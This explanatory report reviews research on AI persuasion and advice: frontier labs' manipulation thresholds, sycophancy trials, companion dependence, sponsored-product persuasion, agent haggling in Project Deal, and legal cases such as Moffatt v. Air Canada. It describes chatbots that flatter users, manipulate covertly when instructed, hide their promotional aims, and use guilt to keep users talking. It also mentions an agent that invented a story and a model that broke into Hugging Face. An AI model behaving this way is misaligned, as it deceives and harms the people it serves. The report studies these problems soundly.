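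Another hope is that rival advisers will cancel each other out, as opposing lawyers are supposed to. If everyone has a good chatbot, the side with the better case might even benefit. But this requires people to hear both sides, so competition would do little for someone who takes all their advice from one chatbot. The advisers must also be about equally good, and Hackenburg and colleagues worry that whoever has the most powerful system will win. The experiments tested only one persuader at a time, so they cannot settle the matter.

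In practice, the facts only loosely limit what a chatbot can argue. A false position has fewer true claims to support it, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them, and people in their own contests were bad at noticing false claims. Many questions, such as which of two investments to choose, also have true points on both sides, so a system can mislead people just by choosing which points to mention.

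These objections apply much more strongly to mass persuasion than to a system that tries to persuade the few people who control it. A handful of engineers or officials can be attentive and well informed and still be wrong, and one mistake by them may be enough to cause harm.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Developers need a way to measure whether a model is too persuasive before it causes a disaster. Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of its safety rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, so that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

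Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first public release. It sets an alert level below the threshold, and a model that reaches this level gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to develop safeguards, which might include monitoring or checks on users' identities, and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must agree before the release goes ahead. The case for release may be stronger if a rival's public model is just as capable and less well guarded, so one company's weak safeguards can help to justify another's release.

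Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches it, arguing that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. It treats manipulation as misuse, and covers the risk that a model undermines human control under separate thresholds. To prevent misuse by its own staff, it relies on background checks and access restrictions, which might stop a rogue employee but not a decision by the company's leaders to slant its chatbot.

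### What the manipulation experiments measured

Applying the threshold requires tests, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation of the company's tests. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, split a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or rated two fictitious food supplements. About a third then talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given a covert goal and told to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked with it when it had the goal but no such instructions, and the rest read cards slanted towards one side. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and decided whether to give up or risk some of their bonus based on that view.

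| Topic | Conversation compared with cards | Effect of adding manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or switched their views, and more agreed to sign a petition; no clear change in donations | No clear difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened or switched their views, and more risked their bonus; no clear change in requests for a financial adviser | More people strengthened their views; otherwise no clear difference |
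| Health | Without manipulative instructions, fewer people strengthened their views; no clear change in actions | More people switched their views |

The cards were slanted too, so these results show what a conversation adds to a one-sided leaflet. They can't be compared directly with the political experiments, which used a neutral conversation as the baseline. The health results may be weak partly because the cards, which the researchers presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

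When instructed to manipulate, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies in the policy studies, but it persuaded people no better on policy than the version that did so in 8.8%. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while disparaging other people or groups was correlated with more. These correlations are weak evidence about any single tactic, because the researchers did not correct for the number they checked. Still, a developer can't judge how persuasive a model is by counting its manipulative replies. It also can't rely on tests in one country, since participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

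Risking a £1 bonus is still far from harm on a severe scale. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to test whether a model can, and Google DeepMind's framework gives no figure for how large a "substantial" change would be, so deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is largely a matter of judgment. King reports that the company is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held personal beliefs and plans to study audio, video and agents.

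### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks and rated it from "low" to "critical". It dropped the category in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It now handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI argues in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune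 (2025) that it remained to be seen how the new approach would work in politics.

Persuasion most plausibly fails the requirement that harm be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Opinions tend to return to what they were, and others have time to answer a campaign of lies. But what people do while persuaded may be permanent. Voters who regret their choice can't rerun the election, and an engineer who releases a dangerous system may not be able to recall it.

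New laws have since brought the subject back. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet requirements in California and in the EU, which also bans some manipulative AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control. OpenAI has defined levels of danger for the other three but not for manipulation, and it too calls its approach exploratory. The companies still disagree, mostly about timing. Google DeepMind tests models on people before release, while OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better.

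OpenAI has a point about influence operations, which may involve many accounts working together. A provider can spot that pattern in its records, but a test of a single conversation would not reveal it. However, a developer can't monitor a model that people download and run themselves. A developer also has to know what a model can do before deciding how closely to monitor it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, by its chief scientist's account in Constantin, the company had underestimated the model. After the breach, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework. The plans it announced cover monitoring, alignment and security but do not mention persuasion.

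## Taking personal advice and company from a chatbot

When someone asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend, see a doctor or leave a job, usually nobody has told the model to persuade them, but its answer can still change what they do. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of those, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

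### From one side of the story to a decision

Suppose a man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister. His account probably leaves out some of what upset her. The chatbot has no other account to compare it with, and its training makes it likely to agree, so it tells him that his reaction was understandable. He feels surer of himself and doesn't call her to apologise. After the next quarrel he opens the chat again, because it made him feel better last time.

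There is good evidence that chatbots agree too readily when people ask them for personal advice. Using an automatic grader, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, so people can sometimes get agreement by insisting. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems that recreated this pressure. In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions as Opus 4.6, though other parts of the training had also changed.

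The problem extends beyond Claude. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

To test how this agreement affects people, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that endorsed their actions or one that disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than people with the disapproving one, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two further experiments, 1,605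 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. These effects were roughly one and a half to three times as large, but the live conversations are a better guide to ordinary use because people had a stake in the conflict.

People who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than people who believed a human had written it, but the flattery affected them just as much. Participants in the live experiment also rated the endorsing chatbot's answers as better and rated their own likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

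These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so the one-point gap could mean that flattery made people more self-righteous or that criticism made them less so. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. The researchers measured blame and not willingness to apologise, so this is not quite a failed replication, but it suggests that much of the earlier effect came from the criticism. If so, sycophancy harms people mainly by depriving them of an objection that might have changed their minds, which is still a real loss to someone in the wrong.

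Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest experiment on sycophancy so far. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt better understood and said they were more likely to act on the advice. However, they were no more certain of their views, so rising confidence is the least supported step in the causal chain.

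The sycophantic group also became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with them. Ibrahim and colleagues think that a chatbot that understands everything immediately makes friends and family look worse by comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't manipulate the gap separately, and the fall in satisfaction was a secondary result.

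There is better evidence that people choose to keep using sycophantic chatbots. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore a poor safeguard.

### Whether people follow the advice, and whether it helps

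*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people later acted on a chatbot's advice. The study randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to spend 20 minutes with GPT-4o discussing either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave advice to the people who discussed hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it.

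The 59.5% figure suggests that people readily say they followed advice about something as minor as a hobby. Some may also have said so to please the researchers. More worryingly, the rate depended little on the stakes. More than 60% of people whose advice a grading model rated as high-stakes still reported following it. When the chatbot had access to a person's details, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%.

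Following the advice didn't make people better off than chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because thinking about a problem is unpleasant, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so it may only mean that motivated people both act more and feel better.

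Luettgau and colleagues did not include a group that had no conversation, so their trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped. It also can't show whether the advice solved the problem, which a well-being questionnaire may miss. For example, a person who finally sees a doctor about a lump has made a good decision even if it leaves them anxious. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter blocked them. The result does not apply to people in crisis, or to someone who talks to an unfiltered chatbot every night for months.

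Trials in health and work show why it is hard to say whether a chatbot's influence is good. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. These patients were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The paper attributes the direction of these changes to the caution that developers train into chatbots. Whether the patients were worse off depends on whether the doctor was right. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. They may have lost direction or had sensible second thoughts, and researchers can't determine which from a questionnaire about commitment.

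### What people gain

Chatbots often give good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared language models' answers with the top-voted answers on Reddit, and ranked the models' higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. Those Reddit answers are a fair standard for people who would otherwise ask strangers online, but a low one for people who could ask a therapist or a wise relative.

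A chatbot can also help people prepare to see a professional. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers invited 5,960 American adults to prepare for a medical appointment by talking to a randomly assigned chatbot, either a basic one or one of two agents designed for the purpose. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about as safe. Participants answered the survey right after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether their appointments went better.

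Short conversations with a chatbot can lift people's mood. In an experiment in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people either discussed emotional topics with a chatbot in three five-minute sessions or wrote about the same topics alone. Those who talked to the chatbot were happier afterwards. This comparison is more informative than one with people who did nothing, because both groups reflected on the same topics.

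The largest benefits come from chatbots built for treatment. In a 2025 trial of one called Therabot, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by about 0.8 standard deviations more among the people who used it, a large effect. But people on the waiting list got no attention, and staff monitored Therabot's conversations. The trial is good evidence for a supervised treatment but much weaker evidence for confiding in a general chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how well such tools work in the long term.

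### Rare conversations and large numbers

Experiments with volunteers will miss rare events, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to grade each conversation for signs that it could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, a chatbot might agree that the user's colleagues are spying on them, judge whether the user is a good person, or write every message in a courtship for the user to send word for word.

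The grader found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and the severe forms of the other two were rarer. Because this potential doesn't always lead to harm, the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

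These conversations look a lot like the midnight quarrel. Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

To see how many people a rate of 0.076% could mean, take 800 million weekly users, which is the figure that Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT. Assume that each user has five conversations a week and that Claude's rate applies to all of them:

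800 million × 5 × 0.00076 ≈ 3 million conversations a week.

The number of people depends on how these conversations are spread among users. If every conversation carries the same independent risk, a user who has five conversations a week has a 1 − (1 − 0.00076)⁵, or about 0.38%, chance of at least one such conversation, which comes to 3 million people. If some users have only such conversations and everyone else has none, the number is 0.00076 × 800 million, or about 600,000 people. The true figure is probably in between, because someone with a persistent false belief is likely to bring it up again. At the 0.048% rate, the same calculation gives between 380,000 and 1.9 million people a week whose conversations show signs of a distorted belief.

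Any of the assumptions could be wrong. ChatGPT may be more or less sycophantic than Claude, and five conversations a week is a guess. Grading errors also matter a great deal when the event is this rare. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the grader's ratings came within one severity level of a human's, which doesn't rule out an error of that size. The figure could also be too low, because their first filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and users who regret following advice may never return to say so.

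### Loneliness and company

Some people use chatbots more for company than for advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which heavy use of companion chatbots is associated with more loneliness, others in which chatbots reduce loneliness, and one that found no measurable effect on social health. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examine different things.

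In the best-known trial, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). On average, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

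For the same amount of use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their topics freely. People who used voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though these advantages faded with heavy use.

In the result that drew the most attention, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people talked, so this is only a correlation. Chatting may have made people lonelier, but people who were already lonely may also have chatted more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study helps, but it can't account for later events, such as a marriage breaking down, that could make someone both lonelier and more likely to chat.

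*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link is weak, though. One standard deviation more intensive use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and one standard deviation less time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations. Chatbot use and time with others were also measured at the same point, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they already had less company.

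*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that AI companions are inherently addictive, though three weeks with an assigned companion may be very different from a year with one the user chose.

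People can come to feel close to a chatbot that wasn't specially designed for it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. How close people felt depended more on repeated use than on whether the chatbot had this information. In a pilot, the model had sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers instructed it not to, an instruction that commercial chatbots may not have.

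### Telling helpful reliance from harmful dependence

Sharma and colleagues graded reliance and attachment separately, which is useful because a person can have one without the other.

| Level | Reliance | Attachment |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot is one tool among many | The user has no emotional bond with it |
| Mild | The user checks it habitually and feels some discomfort without it | The user enjoys the routine but keeps an independent sense of worth |
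| Moderate | The user has trouble functioning without it | The bond takes the place of a relationship |
| Severe | The user cannot get through the day without it | The user's sense of self depends on it |

Reliance isn't harmful just because someone loses a skill. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who navigates by GPS and can no longer steer by the stars has not lost control of their life. By the same reasoning, a man who has a chatbot draft his complaints to the phone company is probably fine. If he can no longer write to his girlfriend without it, he may be giving up something he would want to keep. The difference is whether his decisions still reflect what he knows and cares about.

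Most people seem to keep control when they use a chatbot. Anthropic (2026) summarises a Stanford study of Claude conversations in which people set the direction in nearly three quarters of cases and usually adapted the output before using it. However, the study covered all kinds of work, and people may defer to a chatbot more when they are upset.

Time spent is a poor sign of dependence, since an hour a day may be a language lesson. Better signs are hiding the chatbot from family, cancelling plans in order to use it, or panicking when the service is down. Another warning sign is that nobody else hears about the person's problems, because then nobody else can disagree. But this can also reflect a lack of other options, which taking the chatbot away would not fix. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else",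 and some of Claude's users told it that they couldn't afford a professional.

A chatbot's design can encourage people to connect with others or keep them talking to the chatbot. The well-being app in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) encourages students to connect with other people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users tried to say goodbye. These tactics kept people talking longer. Developers who look only at satisfaction or time spent may not notice the harm. In the Claude data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

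## Buying, negotiating and signing with a chatbot's help

A company that runs a companion app earns more when users keep talking, whereas a shop's chatbot may be able to increase the shop's earnings in one conversation by getting a customer to buy what the shop most wants to sell. Companies and customers also use chatbots to negotiate prices, explain terms, interpret contracts and plan how to get out of them.

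### Choosing what to buy

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to receive after the study. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

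| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

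The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. The search page's rate was close to that, so a good position on the page had little effect by itself. The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the search page's rate. Labels and a warning lowered the chatbot's rate by 5.7 points, but the margin of error runs from no reduction to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the chatbot's effect in place.

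Hiding the persuasion cut the chatbot's advantage over random choice from about 41 points to 21. Yet even when the chatbot persuaded openly, only 22.3% of the people who talked with it reported any bias. Those who did notice usually named the right books, so people's main difficulty was suspecting bias at all.

It is less clear that the chatbot made anyone worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the others. Salvi and colleagues also let people swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, only a net 5% or so of people in the persuasion groups switched from keeping the book to taking the money. The researchers conclude that the chatbot created real conviction. However, around two thirds of people in every group preferred the dollar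 even before the sponsorship was revealed, so most of them can't have valued the book much.

### Choosing between two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, studied a choice that does have a right answer. People in an online experiment set up a savings plan with one of two virtual funds that tracked the same index. Each fund took a fixed commission from every payment and a percentage of the savings at the end. The investor's final sum is

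(payment − commission) × (1 − percentage fee) × market growth.

Market growth is the same for both funds, so which one is better depends on the size of the payments, not on the market. Suppose fund A charges a commission of $1 on each payment and a final fee of 10%, while fund B charges $4 and 2.5%. For someone who pays in $20 at a time, A is better, because $19 × 0.90 = $17.10 and $16 × 0.975 = $15.60. For someone who pays in $100 at a time, B is better, leaving $93.60 against A's $89.10. Few people will see this at a glance, so good advice would help.

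The researchers picked one of the funds at random and told a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini to promote it. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose that fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than among people without advice. When it promoted the worse fund, the share who chose the better one was 29.3 points lower. A chatbot that promoted each fund half the time would leave people about 3 points less likely to choose the better one than if they had no advice, so a persuasive adviser is useful only if it has a reason to recommend the right product.

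In another version, people learned that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, but it influenced them just as much. This is direct evidence that customers don't discount what a seller's chatbot tells them, and it fits the weak effect of the "Sponsored" labels.

Human advisers who earned a commission also steered people, but less effectively. The bank's chatbot beat them by 9.9 points when both promoted the better fund and by 13.6 when both promoted the worse one. These advisers were ordinary participants; professional financial advisers narrowed the gap but did not close it. The funds were virtual and the investors could not compare fees elsewhere, so a real bank's chatbot might have less influence. Still, Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 43% of 836 UK retail investors said they would use AI to decide where to invest.

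### Letting chatbots haggle

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents made the final choices that people had made in the shopping experiments. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. The interviews took less than ten minutes. Anthropic turned each one into a system prompt for an agent and gave every agent $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic says people should not deploy agents this way in the real world.

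The company ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the versions differed, and only the deals from one all-Opus market were carried out. Its agents listed over 500 items and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

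Stronger agents got better results in the mixed markets. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus:

$24.18 ÷ $18.63 ≈ 1.30.

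Buyers with the weaker agent therefore paid about 30% more per deal. But the two averages cover different goods, so part of the gap may not come from bargaining. Anthropic also compared prices for the same item across markets, using the 161 items that sold at least twice. An Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, and an Opus seller received $2.68 more than a Haiku seller. The average price across all deals was $20.05, so a weaker agent cost buyers roughly 12% and sellers roughly 13% per deal. This estimate is better, but it could also be off because the agents chose which deals to pursue.

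The bargaining style people requested from their agents mattered much less. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the gain came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. If this holds more widely, people can't make up for a weak agent by giving it tougher instructions.

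Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. An average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets, and these rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be due to chance, but it could also mean that most people did notice a little. Noticing would be harder in ordinary life, because the bicycle's owner would see only the $38 and have no other result to compare it with.

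The sample limits what anyone can conclude about real markets. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading small second-hand goods with colleagues and spending the company's money. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Every agent was a Claude model, and nobody had much reason to cheat. In a market of strangers, a seller might hide instructions in a listing to make a buyer's agent overpay. Even among colleagues, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and another made up a story about moving house. Many participants still liked the service, and 46% said they would pay for it.

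### Being bound by what a chatbot said

The best-known ruling on a company's refusal to honour what its chatbot promised is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, booked a flight in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Its answer, quoted by the law firm Lerners, allowed them 90 days from the ticket's issue to apply. The answer also linked to a page that ruled out such refunds, but Moffatt did not open it. Air Canada's employees later refused the refund.

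The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which broadly means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the tribunal held that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had claimed $880 and received $650.88 in damages. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* quotes the tribunal's summary of one of the airline's arguments, that the chatbot was in effect "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this argument. It also rejected the argument from the linked page because, as Business Law Today explains, customers need not check one part of a website against another.

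The decision gives companies a good reason to test what their chatbots tell customers, but its authority is limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Barry Sookman calls it both a milestone and an incremental step, since earlier law already dealt with people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. The ruling came from a tribunal, not a court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. A better-prepared company might also do better. The tribunal rejected a defence based on the airline's contract because Air Canada had not supplied the relevant terms. In an email discussion that included Daly, one lawyer quoted this reason and wondered whether such terms would survive scrutiny against a consumer.

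The ruling leaves open most of the important questions about agents that make contracts. Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information about a refund but did not negotiate a fare or sell a ticket, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a program can agree to a deal. If a dealer's chatbot accepts an offer of $1 for a new car, a buyer who knows this must be a mistake has not reasonably relied on anything. *Moffatt* therefore does not help the buyer, and a court would have to decide whether there was a contract at all. *Moffatt* also does not help a customer who wants to get out of a purchase their own agent made in their name, such as a second snowboard, because the seller has not misled anyone.

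The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Anthropic therefore overstates the gap when it writes that legal frameworks for AI agents that make deals for their users "simply don't exist yet". But the act dates from 1999, when electronic agents followed fixed rules. Courts still have to work out how it applies to an agent that interprets a ten-minute interview and gets its user's wishes wrong.

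### Asking a model what a contract means

People who accept that a contract binds them can still disagree about what it means. In March 2026 a Delaware judge (Will, 2026, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*) had to interpret the phrase "intentional act of dishonesty" in a contract for the sale of a video game studio. The studio's new owner, Krafton, had cause to fire three of its leaders if they had committed such an act. The contract did not define the phrase, so the judge consulted dictionaries. Krafton argued that any deliberate act was enough, even if the person did not mean to deceive anyone. The judge rejected this reading because it would make the word "intentional" redundant, and because the other grounds for dismissal, such as fraud and felonies, all involved serious wrongdoing.

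Some lawyers would like judges to consult language models as well as dictionaries. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, explored the idea in a separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). A landscaper had installed a trampoline at ground level, a child was hurt on it, and the landscaper's insurer denied that the work counted as "landscaping". Newsom used chatbots only to explore the word's meaning, asking ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing such a trampoline was landscaping. Both replied that it could be. Their answers did not affect the result, which depended on what the landscaper had written in his insurance application.

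Newsom argues that models may reflect how ordinary people use a phrase because they learn from vast amounts of everyday writing. A dictionary lists what "landscaping" can mean, but not whether the word covers installing a trampoline in a garden. Models are also cheap, which matters to people who can't afford a long argument over one clause. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman go further and propose using models to measure how ambiguous a clause is and to fill gaps in what the parties wrote.

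James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein reply in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025) that the results are brittle, and that nobody has shown that the models measure what their supporters think they measure. Newer models may fix the brittleness by giving the same answer however someone words the question. The second objection is harder to answer, because a chatbot's answer reflects its post-training as well as everyday writing. A very consistent answer may only show what raters at one company liked. Asking a model repeatedly also doesn't survey English speakers, who might not all answer yes even if the model always does.

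Contracts raise a further difficulty because courts want to know what the particular parties agreed to. In the Krafton case, the parties had negotiated the definition of cause, and Will relied on how its parts fitted together. A model can also read the whole contract if someone supplies it, but each side would have an incentive to try many prompts and show the judge only the answer it liked. A court that wants to use a model should at least choose the question, the model and the number of attempts before anyone sees an answer.

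### Asking ChatGPT how to avoid a payment

The Krafton case is also the best-documented example of someone using a chatbot to try to get out of a contract. Will's account consists of findings based on evidence from a three-day trial, not allegations.

In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus an earnout, an extra payment to the sellers if the studio did well after the sale. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to a maximum payment of $250 million at revenue of about $150 million. A buyer can avoid an earnout by holding back the acquired company's products, so the contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of the studio, including its release dates.

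By May 2025 Krafton was forecasting an earnout of $191.8 million if *Subnautica 2* went on sale that August. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought he had agreed to a bad deal. On 2 June his colleague Maria Park warned him that firing the studio's leaders, even for cause, would probably not remove the earnout and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, and its answer was also that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel".

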